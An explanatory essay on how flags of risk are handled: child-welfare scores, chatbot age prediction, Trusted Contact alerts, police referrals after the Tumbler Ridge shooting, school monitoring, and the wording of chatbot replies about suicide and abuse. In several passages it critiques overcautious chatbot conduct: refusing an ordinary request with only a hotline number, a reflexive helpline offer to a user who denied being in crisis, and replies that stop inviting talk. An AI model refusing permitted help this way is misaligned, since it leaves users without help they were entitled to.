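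*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compared children just above the score that triggers a default investigation with children just below it. Those above it had fewer injuries in the following two months and received more preventive care, apparently because of the investigation itself rather than removal by a court. This supports the view that many of the extra "false alarms" did some good. But parents of children above the threshold were more likely to go to jail. Jailing a parent may protect a child from violence, or it may take away a parent whose offence had nothing to do with the child. Two months is also too short to show whether families later avoided doctors and teachers.

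If a false alarm is defined as an investigation without an upheld allegation, false alarms fell in all three risk groups, and the objection about high-scoring families largely disappears. The welfare conclusion then depends mainly on whether the tool caused the improvements. False alarms rose among abuse reports over the same period, which offers some reassurance that the tool caused the fall in false alarms. Misses can't be checked this way, because the county never screens out an abuse report.

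The 2026 paper gives enough detail for others to criticise it, but a team that had not helped to build the tool might have defined errors differently. An earlier independent evaluation, Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), was less favourable. It found signs that decisions to investigate had become more accurate, but also a possible slight fall in accuracy on another measure. It covered only the tool's first 17 months, a shorter period than the 2026 paper covered, so small effects were hard to detect.

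### The dispute over race

The finding that the tool narrowed the racial gap seems to contradict a widely reported analysis from Carnegie Mellon University. In 2022 the Associated Press reported that, between August 2016 and May 2018, the tool's scores would have put 32.5 percent of Black children reported for neglect under a "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8 percent of White children. Workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. In a fuller account, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues estimated that the tool, deciding alone, would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than White children, compared with a gap of 9 points for the workers who used it.

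County officials called the research "hypothetical" and pointed out that workers could always override the tool. They were right that the 20-point figure does not describe what had happened to families. The analysis is still relevant because it shows what would happen if workers stopped overriding the scores, and the county had made investigation the default for the highest ones.

The two studies disagree much less once their comparisons are side by side.

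| Racial gap in investigations, in percentage points | Workers without the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | not measured | 9 | 20 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | not measured |

The Carnegie Mellon researchers compared the tool alone with workers using it, and Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers with and without the tool. Workers using the tool can make better decisions than either the tool alone or workers without it. A county deciding whether to introduce a score needs the comparison between workers with and without it. The comparison with the tool alone is more useful to a county considering automating the decision or making overrides harder.

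Adding a tool with a large gap to a group of workers with a smaller one can produce a gap smaller than either if workers use the score only for information they lack. A worker who was about to investigate a Black family without much reason might be reassured by a low score, but set aside a high score that comes mostly from old public records. Similarly, Grimon and Mills estimated that relying on their tool alone would have led to investigations of considerably more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated, with no sign that this would have prevented more harm.

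The danger to children might differ between the groups, so none of these gaps measures unfairness by itself. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing Black and White children who were equally likely to enter foster care if left at home. In that comparison, the gap was 8.8 to 10.4 points before the tool and 6.2 to 7.2 points afterwards. These are their most relevant estimates, but they treat foster care as a sign of real danger. If courts remove Black children more readily than White children in the same danger, the estimates understate the unfairness both before and after the tool.

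### When the score was wrong

After Allegheny County introduced its tool, it discovered that a technical fault had been miscalculating some of the model's inputs, so screeners had unknowingly seen wrong scores for some referrals. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, uses this fault to study how closely people follow a wrong score. It compares the scores screeners saw with the recalculated scores they should have seen.

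After screeners began using the tool, their decisions moved closer to its scores. But the screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when screening out the family required a supervisor's approval.

Suppose the fault had dropped Marcus's earlier investigation and the boy's time on probation, so that the screener saw a 9 instead of the high-risk notice. The screener would still have had the family's file and the neighbour's account. A screener who read the file might well have investigated despite the 9, perhaps without suspecting that the number was wrong. This would explain the study's result even if screeners had no special talent for spotting errors, since they and the corrected score draw on the same records.

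The study is encouraging about software faults, but less so about faults in the records. If the county's database attaches a cousin's jail stay to Marcus, the score will be too high and the file will appear to confirm it. Most of the errors in the study were small, and the software fault affected only a small fraction of referrals, so the study offers little evidence about how people would respond to scores that were badly wrong for months. Agreement with the corrected score also doesn't prove that a decision was right for the child.

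### Why workers ignored the middle of the scale

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, could read what workers said, whereas De-Arteaga and her colleagues had to infer what screeners were thinking from their decisions. Douglas County, Colorado, had just introduced a similar tool and was testing it in a randomised trial in which only some teams could see the scores. The county filmed 52 team meetings, and the researchers were able to transcribe 41 of them, covering 207 referrals.

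Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in between. When a score conflicted with their own view, they usually reasoned that the tool relied on old history or lacked information about the family's situation. The researchers found only two cases in which a team changed its decision because of a high score. They found no hostility to the tool in principle.

Workers have some reason to ignore a middling score, which may mean only that a family is about as risky as most, but a scale from 1 to 20 makes it hard to know which scores are middling. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, a score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance of removal within two years, and a score of 20 meant 48 percent. A 15 may look unremarkable next to a 20, but only about 2 percent of the children in the trial were removed during it. If removal were a good sign of danger and a miss were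 20 times as bad as a false alarm, 14 percent would be about three times the threshold for acting. The tool displayed these percentages in a corner of the screen, yet the teams seem to have discussed only the scores.

Two changed decisions in 207 referrals may also seem hard to reconcile with the fall in injuries in the other Colorado county. The Douglas County tool may have done little. The full trial there found some change in investigation rates, but the pandemic disrupted the trial, which was too small to detect effects on children. Alternatively, the transcripts may not capture the most important effect. If a score leads a team to spend longer discussing who has custody before deciding to investigate, nobody in the meeting would mention a change, because the team has not changed its mind. Eiermann and colleagues also filmed the meetings soon after the tool was introduced, when workers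 had little experience of when to trust it.

Experience also affects how workers use a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to send a referral for investigation, even when the score and other case features were the same. Senior workers may notice dangers that junior ones overlook, or they may have seen a child die after a colleague closed a report and now accept many more false alarms to avoid another miss. In Allegheny, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap varied less between screeners after the county introduced the tool, mainly because the screeners with the largest gaps moved closer to the rest. A shared score can make workers' decisions more alike, but unless workers also agree on how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss, whether a family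 gets a visit will still depend partly on which worker takes the call.

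## What schools and chatbot companies do after a flag

Hotline workers in Colorado and Pennsylvania could read a family's file before acting on a score, but the people who handle flags at a chatbot company or a school often have little besides what the flagged person wrote. Their responses range from a more careful reply to a call to the police, and differ most in how easy they are to undo. A chatbot can correct itself in its next message, and a company can lift a restriction within a day. But nobody can make a relative forget a warning, and an arrest may stay on record even if prosecutors drop the case.

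The mildest response is to change what the chatbot writes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes two such changes that OpenAI announced in October. If a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that the user could misuse. It will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, regardless of their age or reason for asking. The second change doesn't depend on a flag, so it covers every would-be attacker, but it also gives historians less detail.

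### Guessing a user's age

A company can also restrict what a flagged person can do with its chatbot. In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model to predict which ChatGPT users are under 18. According to its *Our approach to age prediction*, the model bases its predictions on how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and what age they have given. Users it classifies as under 18 get a version with less graphic violence, no sexual or violent role play, and limits on depictions of self-harm and on content that promotes extreme dieting.

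When the model is unsure of a user's age, OpenAI gives them the restricted version. It accepts restricting more adults by mistake so that fewer teenagers get the unrestricted version. That seems reasonable for role play, since an adult loses little by going without it for a day.

OpenAI does not seem to have published error rates for its age-prediction system. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. That figure does not cover adults classified as minors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18 and the system also classifies 5 percent of adults as minors, a rate invented for illustration. It would restrict 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of those restricted would be adults.

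An adult misjudged as a minor can appeal by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, a company that verifies ages for OpenAI. The appeal is quick, but some adults will put up with the restrictions rather than send a photograph of their face or passport to a company they may never have heard of. Selfies also work worst for the young adults who most need them. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested age-estimation software in 2024, the best program was wrong by an average of 3.1 years on one set of visa photographs. A program with that margin of error could easily mistake Dana, who is nineteen, for a minor, and she would then need to send a document.

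Mistakes about age matter more when they affect how a company responds to other signs of risk. OpenAI plans to apply its stricter limits on violence and weapons to users it predicts are under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that the company would try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18, and the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. If ChatGPT mistook Dana for a minor and noticed her distress, her parents might be told about it without her consent. Contacting someone's parents may require much more certainty that the person is under 18 than withholding role play does.

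### Telling someone the user trusts

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name another adult, such as a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact has a week to accept, and either person can end the arrangement at any time.

Because users opt in, a false alarm does less harm. They knew it could happen and chose who would be told. They can also avoid naming a relative who is causing their distress. But the feature does nothing for people who never sign up, and someone who hides suicidal thoughts from everybody seems unlikely to sign up.

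Once the feature is active, an automated system looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. This reduces misses, since no staff could read every conversation, but it would probably still miss Dana.

If the system raises a flag, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. The warning can reduce the harm from both errors. A user the system has misunderstood can phone the contact first and explain, while a user in danger may ask for help even if OpenAI's reviewers later dismiss the flag. But because the warning comes before the review, users whom the reviewers later clear also see it, and some may stop confiding in ChatGPT.

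A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation. This reduces false alarms but adds some misses, because reviewers sometimes dismiss a real case. OpenAI tries to finish each review in under an hour, which is fast for a review team but slow for someone about to act, so ChatGPT itself still has to point the user to a helpline or the emergency services.

If the reviewers confirm the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way. It asks them to check in and links to expert advice, but includes no transcript or details of the chat. This protects the user's privacy whether or not the flag was right, but the contact can't tell a passing remark from a plan, and might panic over very little or wait days to call when the danger is serious. OpenAI concedes that a notice may not always reflect exactly what the person is experiencing.

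Teenagers have less control over who is alerted. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes alerts to parents who have linked their account to their child's. Again, a person reviews the case before the alert is sent, and the parents don't get access to the conversation. A teenager whose parent is the problem cannot choose another adult, such as an aunt, to receive the alert instead.

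### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI also reports to the police some users who seem likely to hurt other people, though it did not report the best-known case.

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two members of her family at home, then five children and an educator at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Mother Jones (2026) reports that local police already knew of other worrying behaviour.

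O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which a referral required. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to alert the police. *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a lawsuit alleges OpenAI rejected two internal recommendations to alert them. If so, the software detected her account and at least some of the staff understood the danger, but the threshold for referral kept the company from telling the police.

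TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes OpenAI's earlier rule, which allowed a referral for "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Under the revised criteria, OpenAI can refer a user to police even if the user has not discussed the target, means or timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if the company discovered it today.

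OpenAI's published wording has changed much less than its practice. In April 2026, the company still described its standard as an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It is hard to see how reviewers can judge an attack imminent when the user has given no hint of when it might happen, so "imminent" now seems to require less evidence than it did. Nobody could have predicted from the wording of the two rules that they would lead to opposite decisions about this account.

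Some of the change probably came before the shooting. Sixteen days after it, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". A lower threshold prevents misses among new cases, but reviewers have to recheck old cases to find earlier misses. If they were already using looser criteria in January, they could have applied them to the accounts they had banned the previous summer, but O'Leary does not mention any such review.

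The ban also failed, because Van Rootselaar had a second account that OpenAI's system for catching banned users did not detect. The company discovered it after the police released her name. A ban stops a person from using one account, but it may also end the company's best chance of noticing that they are getting worse. Banning is therefore a poor response to someone who needs monitoring, though it makes sense for someone who wants the chatbot's help with violence.

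### Why one miss cannot set the threshold

Any threshold that leaves some users unreported, even a good one, will eventually miss someone who goes on to kill. This miss therefore doesn't show that the old threshold was too high, even though a lower one would have led to a referral.

To judge the threshold, OpenAI would need to know how many other accounts looked like Van Rootselaar's in June 2025. Suppose there are 1,000 such accounts for each user who commits a mass shooting, and a police visit prevents one shooting in four. Police would then make 4,000 visits for each shooting they prevented, or 500 for each life saved if a shooting kills eight people. They would make 80 visits per prevented shooting if there were 20 such accounts, and 400,000 if there were 100,000. Most people would probably accept 80 visits to prevent a massacre, and few would accept 400,000. The shooting itself gives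 almost no information about which figure is closer to the truth.

The one-in-four figure is also a guess. Police already knew about Van Rootselaar, and a report from OpenAI might have given them the information they still needed to act, or it might have left them with no more power to act than before.

The public hears far more about misses than about false alarms, as it does with justice agencies. A referral that prevents an attack looks much like a false alarm, because no attack happens. Someone who set the threshold based on the news would lower it after every attack and rarely find a reason to raise it.

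### The argument over wider reporting

After the shooting, OpenAI told reporters that it had to weigh public safety against privacy and the risk of over-enforcement, because an unannounced police visit can distress young people and their families. The company had an obvious interest in defending its decision, but the concern is real and applies to Marcus, who was exhausted and not dangerous.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Canadian law professor Michael Geist objects to lowering the bar for referrals. He argues that a duty to report would push companies to watch their users more closely, and would presumably extend to email, text messages and stored documents. He accepts that a report would have been better than a ban in this case, but only with hindsight, and thinks OpenAI should be judged by whether it had a sound process and followed it. He wants the law to make companies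 publish their referral standards and an annual count of referrals.

Publishing the standards would be a clear improvement, because OpenAI's wording revealed so little. The count is less useful by itself. OpenAI has since said it made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day, but it gave no breakdown. The number would be reassuring if 50 of those users had been preparing an attack and alarming if none had. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives exact figures for other things, such as the 28 emergency requests for data it received from governments in the first half of 2026, and its 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation. Those requests came from officials, so they don't measure how often OpenAI itself contacts the police.

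Courts may change the threshold before legislators do. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026. Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026) notes that the case centres on a duty to warn the police, which no court has ever applied to an AI company. The closest precedent is *Tarasoff*, in which California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the courts in December to dismiss the claims, arguing that it has no such special duty.

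The comparison with therapists gives each side some support. A therapist knows the patient, can ask questions and usually sees a few dozen people, while OpenAI has a huge number of users whom its staff have never met. But by June 2025, its staff had read enough of this user's conversations to ban her. A duty limited to accounts that humans have already reviewed would be much narrower than a duty to find every dangerous user.

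OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. This is a fairly strong defence of the chatbot's replies but a weaker one of the company's overall response, because a person who has received the same advice 500 times is evidently not taking it. Some refusals may have concerned harmless requests, so the total doesn't measure the number of warning signs. Still, an unusually high number of refusals could trigger a human review of the account.

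If a company is liable for failing to report a killer but not for reporting a harmless user, its cost ratio will be far higher than the public's, and it will report too many people. A law that created a duty to warn could reduce this problem by also letting people sue over careless reports.

### Anthropic's reports to the police

Anthropic has also reported users, most often over threats against the company. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises police records obtained by the *San Francisco Standard*. Anthropic made at least nine reports to the city's police in 2026 about threats to its staff or offices. Five of the reports were about messages sent to Claude or to Anthropic's customer-support service. The table lists three of those five, along with two cases from elsewhere.

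| Date in 2026 | What the user wrote | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| June | He would come to the office with his pistol | Anthropic reported him; he kept his account |
| 29 July | They would bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon | Anthropic told police the next day; no known arrest |
| August | He had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights" | Anthropic banned him and told police four days later; no arrest or charge by 4 September |
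| 26 September | She would "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office | Deputies arrested her at home; she faced a felony charge |
| 24 November | He would blow up the headquarters | South Korean police visited his home on 2 December, found no explosives and closed the case |

The August case shows how little an outcome can reveal about whether a user was dangerous. The user told the *Standard* that he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him when the paper published its story. He may well have been joking, but a man who had meant it would have had good reason to say the same. The lack of an arrest doesn't prove he was harmless either, since police can lack evidence against a dangerous person.

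The Florida case is just as uncertain, despite the arrest. According to the arrest report, as described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), the woman wrote the threat on 26 September and added the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, and a human team reviewed them because of their severity and then reported her. She later said that she uses AI like a diary. A court set her arraignment for 2 November. She is charged with making a written threat, so even a conviction would not show that she would have attacked anybody. Florida's law also requires that another person could have viewed the threat, and her lawyer might argue that she thought she was writing to a machine.

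In South Korea, the police concluded that the man posed no danger, which makes his case the most likely false alarm of the five. He said he had been angry with Claude's answers and had sworn at it as a joke. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that Anthropic sent his message and details to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. Kim's *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (2026) reports that officers went to his flat eight days after he wrote the message, with a tactical unit standing by.

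If he had been serious, eight days would have been far too long. The July user said the bombing would happen that same afternoon, and Anthropic reported it the next day. A report that late can help police investigate or prevent a later attempt, but it cannot stop an attack at the time the user gave. The company may have used its own security in the meantime, and the office was closed that week. Claude immediately replied by offering a suicide helpline to the user, who had just written that they were not in crisis.

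Anthropic's staff did not always believe the threats they reported. The analyst who spoke to the police in July did not find the threat credible. The employee who reported the August message wanted a record of it and was not worried about his own safety. But in June, a security employee found that the user had a history of violence and thought he might mean his threat, although he lived in Oklahoma, where Anthropic has no office. That user later said the company "did what it was supposed to do".

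A note in a police file harms the user much less than a tactical unit outside the door, but Anthropic cannot control which of these follows. An employee in San Francisco who only wants to document a threat may set off an armed police response in another country.

The records cover only threats to Anthropic in its home city, so they cannot show whether the company reports threats to itself more readily than threats to others. It would have a motive to do so, because a missed threat would hurt its own staff, while a false alarm would hurt a stranger. The staff also have reason to be afraid. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) mentions that days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said that an executive would be killed.

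Brinsa complains that Anthropic has not published a threshold. Its privacy policy allows it to share data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. That is broader than OpenAI's rule, since it covers property and does not require the harm to be imminent. But the policy only permits sharing, so users cannot tell from it when Anthropic will share data.

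The police may not know much more. Daniel Boguslaw, an investigative reporter who is critical of Anthropic's security work, points out that in the August case the company gave officers the user's identity but refused to show them his messages, citing internal policy. Withholding a transcript from a friend, as Trusted Contact does, protects the user, because the friend can ask how they are. Withholding it from the police seems much harder to justify once they have a name, because they have to decide whether to visit an alleged gunman without being able to check whether Anthropic misunderstood him.

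### Schools that monitor pupils' writing

Many American schools use software that scans what students write in their school accounts for signs of suicide, violence or abuse. One large supplier, Gaggle, sends alerts to school officials, who decide what to do.

Some of the best figures on these alerts come from Lawrence, Kansas, where an Associated Press investigation by Sharon Lurye (2025) used public records to analyse about 1,200 incidents that Gaggle flagged over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. If the officials were right, precision was a little over a third. That is far higher than for most suicide-prediction models, and it would be acceptable if every alert led to a quiet conversation with a counsellor.

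Some alerts lead to psychiatric examinations or arrests. Lurye reports that in Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those examinations may have saved lives and others may have frightened children who needed only a conversation, but the figures do not show which. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after software flagged an offensive joke about killing people that she had made in a chat with classmates. According to her family, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Her parents sued the school system.

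The software was only partly to blame. She had typed the words, and a Tennessee law requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately. Such a law removes the chance for an adult to read the rest of the chat and decide to phone her mother instead. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the school had treated the joke as a teachable moment rather than a police matter.

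Pupils in Lawrence have also sued. In one photography class, Gaggle had flagged pictures as nudity and automatically deleted them from pupils' accounts. Pupils who had kept copies could show that the software was wrong, but pupils without copies had lost the evidence they would need to appeal. Moving the pictures to a locked folder until somebody had looked at them would have protected the pupils equally well.

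Arrests seem to be a small share of outcomes, but nobody has a national count. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, 44 percent of teachers said that the police had contacted at least one pupil at their school because of flagged behaviour. Each of those teachers' schools could have had one such pupil among thousands of alerts, or many. There is even less evidence on how often the software misses pupils at risk. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023), by Lynsay Ayer and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with people who use the software. Some described pupils in danger whom they would not otherwise have found, but there was little data on how accurate the alerts were or whether they prevented deaths. Pupils who know that the school reads their documents can write on their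 own phones instead.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A reviewer's correct decision does no good if it doesn't reach the people acting on the flag. In October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was sitting outside after football practice with an empty crisp packet. A gun-detection camera system made by Omnilert flagged the packet as a weapon.

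Omnilert told the BBC that one of its reviewers had confirmed the image and passed it to the school district's safety team. That team saw that there was no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal, who had not realised this, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with their guns drawn, made Allen kneel and handcuffed him before they found the packet.

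Of the three people who assessed the alert, the first got it wrong, the second got it right, and the third acted on outdated information. Omnilert maintained that its system had worked as designed, which is true in the narrow sense that a human checked the image. But the alert reached the principal before the check was finished, and the cancellation did not reach her in time. Trusted Contact avoids this problem by having reviewers finish before anyone else is notified. A school that may have a gunman outside cannot always wait, so it needs cancellations that are as noticeable as the alerts, and officers who check whether the alert still stands before they get out of the car.

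### What human reviewers can correct

Companies usually respond to worries about false alarms by pointing out that a person checks every serious flag. How much this helps depends on what the person can see. OpenAI's reviewers assess the flagged message along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. This context would probably have been enough to clear Marcus.

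Even with the whole conversation, reviewers can correct only some errors. They can notice that a threat belongs to a novel or that an exhausted father is exaggerating, but they usually cannot find out whether a user really owns a rifle. When Allegheny's screeners resisted wrong scores, they had a caller's account and a family's file to compare with the software's output. A chatbot company's reviewers mostly have the same text as the classifier, so both may misjudge a joke that looks exactly like a threat. Anthropic's security employee did better in the Oklahoma case because he ran a background check. Such checks add evidence, but they also mean that an angry message about a refund can lead a company to look into a customer's past.

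Workload limits reviewers as well. The imaginary classifier that checked a million users for suicidal intent produced 11,335 flags. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 945 hours, a week's work for almost 24 full-time reviewers. A service with 500 million users would need nearly 12,000 reviewers if it ran the check every week. OpenAI describes the team behind Trusted Contact as small. Many of its users will not have signed up for the feature, but its automated system must still pass on a far smaller share of conversations than the imaginary classifier does. The number of reviewers therefore helps set the threshold, as the number of investigators does in child welfare, and a company that wants fewer misses may have to hire people before it changes any software.

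Time pressure makes these decisions harder. A reviewer may have months of conversation to read and only an hour to decide about a possible suicide. Anthropic took from a Friday afternoon until Tuesday morning to report the August threat. This gave its staff time to think, but a real attacker could have acted before the report was made.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published the share of flags that reviewers dismiss, how often two reviewers disagree, or how many police referrals turned out to be justified. The last is hard to measure because a police visit that finds nothing may have been needless or may have changed somebody's mind. The first two are easy to produce, since a company already knows how many flags its reviewers dismiss and could measure disagreement by having two people independently review a sample of cases.

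## How a model should word a guess about a person

Human reviewers see only a tiny share of conversations, so the chatbot's next message is usually the only response to a warning sign. A model may also write a guess about a person for someone else, such as a teacher, doctor or caseworker. The two settings need different wording. A user can correct a chatbot's wrong guess in their next message, though the guess may hurt them. A caseworker may act on a wrong guess about a client without the client ever knowing about it.

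### Four replies to one message

Suppose Dana writes, "Can you help me write notes to go with some things I'm giving my friends? I won't need them any more." She may be suicidal, or she may be moving abroad.

A chatbot that diagnoses her might reply, "You are showing signs of suicidal depression and need professional help." If she is suicidal, she may be relieved that her distress is visible. But a label is easy to deny, and she may worry about who else will hear of it. If she is moving abroad, the chatbot has given her an alarming opinion about her mental health based on two sentences, and she might believe it.

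The reply "Of course! Who is the first note for?" ignores the sign that Dana may be suicidal. It is the best reply if she is moving, but if she is suicidal, the chatbot has helped her prepare and missed what may be the only chance for anyone to ask. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told a chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. She had been far more open than Dana, but only with the chatbot, so nobody else could respond.

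Another chatbot might give a hotline number and refuse to help: "I can't help with this. If you are in crisis, call or text 988." If she is suicidal, the number for the American crisis line could save her life. But the refusal comes just after she has hinted at the truth, and she may conclude that hinting was a mistake. If she is moving, she loses the help she wanted and doesn't know why a request about gifts led to a crisis line.

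A better reply might be: "I can help with those. You said you won't need these things any more. That may just mean you're moving, but people sometimes give things away when they're thinking about ending their life. Are you having thoughts of suicide? If you are, I'd like to hear about it, and you can call or text 988 at any hour. If not, who is the first note for?" If she is suicidal, she can say so without having to raise the subject herself. If she isn't, she has read a few sentences she didn't need, which may irritate her, or upset her if she has lost a friend to suicide.

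This reply repeats her own words so that she can see what prompted the question. It also mentions an innocent explanation, that she is moving. Someone who wants to hide her plans can simply agree, but without that explanation the question would sound more like an accusation. The chatbot offers to help but does not draft anything yet, since the notes could be goodbyes. Refusing to help until she proves she is safe would give her a reason to lie.

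How a model phrases a question also matters. Rose McCabe and colleagues studied recordings of 319 psychiatric outpatient visits in *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* (2017). About three quarters of the questions about suicidal thoughts invited a "no", as in "You're not having thoughts of harming yourself?", and patients were more likely to deny such thoughts when doctors asked this way. Doctors may have chosen that wording when they already expected a "no", so it may not explain the whole difference, but asking neutrally has no downside for a chatbot.

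### Does asking about suicide cause harm?

*Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (Gould et al., 2005) found no evidence that asking teenagers about suicide puts the idea into their heads, as many people fear. In a trial with 2,342 pupils at six New York high schools, half answered a survey that included questions about suicide and half answered one without them. In a second survey two days later, 4.7 percent of the pupils who had been asked about suicide and 3.9 percent of the others reported having suicidal thoughts since the first survey, a difference that could easily be chance. Pupils with depression or a previous attempt were no worse off for having answered the questions.

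Mike Crawford and colleagues (2011) ran a similar trial with 443 British general-practice patients who had signs of depression. About two weeks later, patients whom the researchers had asked about suicide were no more likely than the rest to feel that life was not worth living. The result is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third in the odds of feeling this way to a rise of about a fifth. Tara Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies, none of which found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts. A later meta-analysis by Caroline Blades and colleagues (2018) found a small decrease, but it relied partly on before-and-after comparisons, and distressed people often improve over time anyway.

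This is good evidence that asking about suicide does little or no harm in surveys and clinics, but none of these trials tested a chatbot that raises the subject when the user wanted help with something else. Unlike someone filling in a health questionnaire, Dana does not expect personal questions. The shock of being asked is probably small, but a company with millions of users could measure it by randomising the wording of the question.

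A "no" is harder to interpret. Katie Busch, Jan Fawcett and Douglas Jacobs (2003) studied patients who died by suicide in hospital or soon after leaving. Where staff had recorded the patient's last answer about suicidal thoughts, 78 percent had denied having any. Suppose the probability that Dana is suicidal is 3 percent, and that half of suicidal users would deny it. Of 200 people in her position, 6 would be suicidal, and 3 of those would say "no", along with the other 194. A "no" therefore lowers the probability only to about 1.5 percent.

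That is still above the 1 percent threshold for a gentle question in the earlier example, but a second question does more harm than the first because she will see that the chatbot did not believe her. The chatbot should therefore help with the notes and ask again only if she writes something new that suggests danger.

### Asking about abuse when someone may be watching

A question about abuse can be dangerous if the abuser sees it. The World Health Organization advises health workers to ask about partner violence when a woman's injuries or symptoms suggest it, instead of asking every patient. Its 2014 clinical handbook tells them never to raise the subject unless she is alone, because even a female companion could be the abuser's mother or sister.

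Asking also has limited proven benefit. Lorna O'Doherty and colleagues (2015) reviewed 13 trials of screening for partner violence, with almost 15,000 women. Screening identified more abused women, but the review found no good evidence that it reduced violence or improved health. Only one trial looked for harm, and it found none. The trials took place in clinics, where staff could usually see the woman alone.

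A chatbot can't see who is in the room. For "A Stalker's Paradise" (2018), Diana Freed and colleagues spoke to survivors of partner violence and the professionals who help them. Abusers often owned the victim's phone or account, or forced her to reveal her passwords. In telephone appointments, some clinicians ask questions that a patient can answer with "yes" or "no", so anyone overhearing the patient learns little. This doesn't work in a chat, where the question stays on the screen with the answer.

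Suppose a woman writes that she is always walking on eggshells around her boyfriend. A cautious first reply would be, "That sounds exhausting. Does anyone else use this device or read these chats?" If her boyfriend saw this reply, it would reveal less than a question about violence. If she says the chat is private, the chatbot can ask whether he has ever hurt her or made her afraid. The chatbot should not tell her to leave at once, because violence often escalates around a separation.

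The software around the chatbot needs the same care as its replies. If a user's partner checks her phone, an automatic title such as "Signs of an abusive partner" could put her in danger even if every reply was discreet. So could a notification, or a remark the chatbot draws from memory a week later. Deleting the conversation may also add to her partner's suspicion. The chatbot can explain that the chat may stay in her history and suggest using a friend's phone, but she knows best what her partner checks.

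### When a chatbot stops inviting a reply

The hotline reply to Dana resembles a pattern that Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) measured in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. They found that OLMo-2-32b, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, became less likely to invite further talk as users showed more signs of suicide risk.

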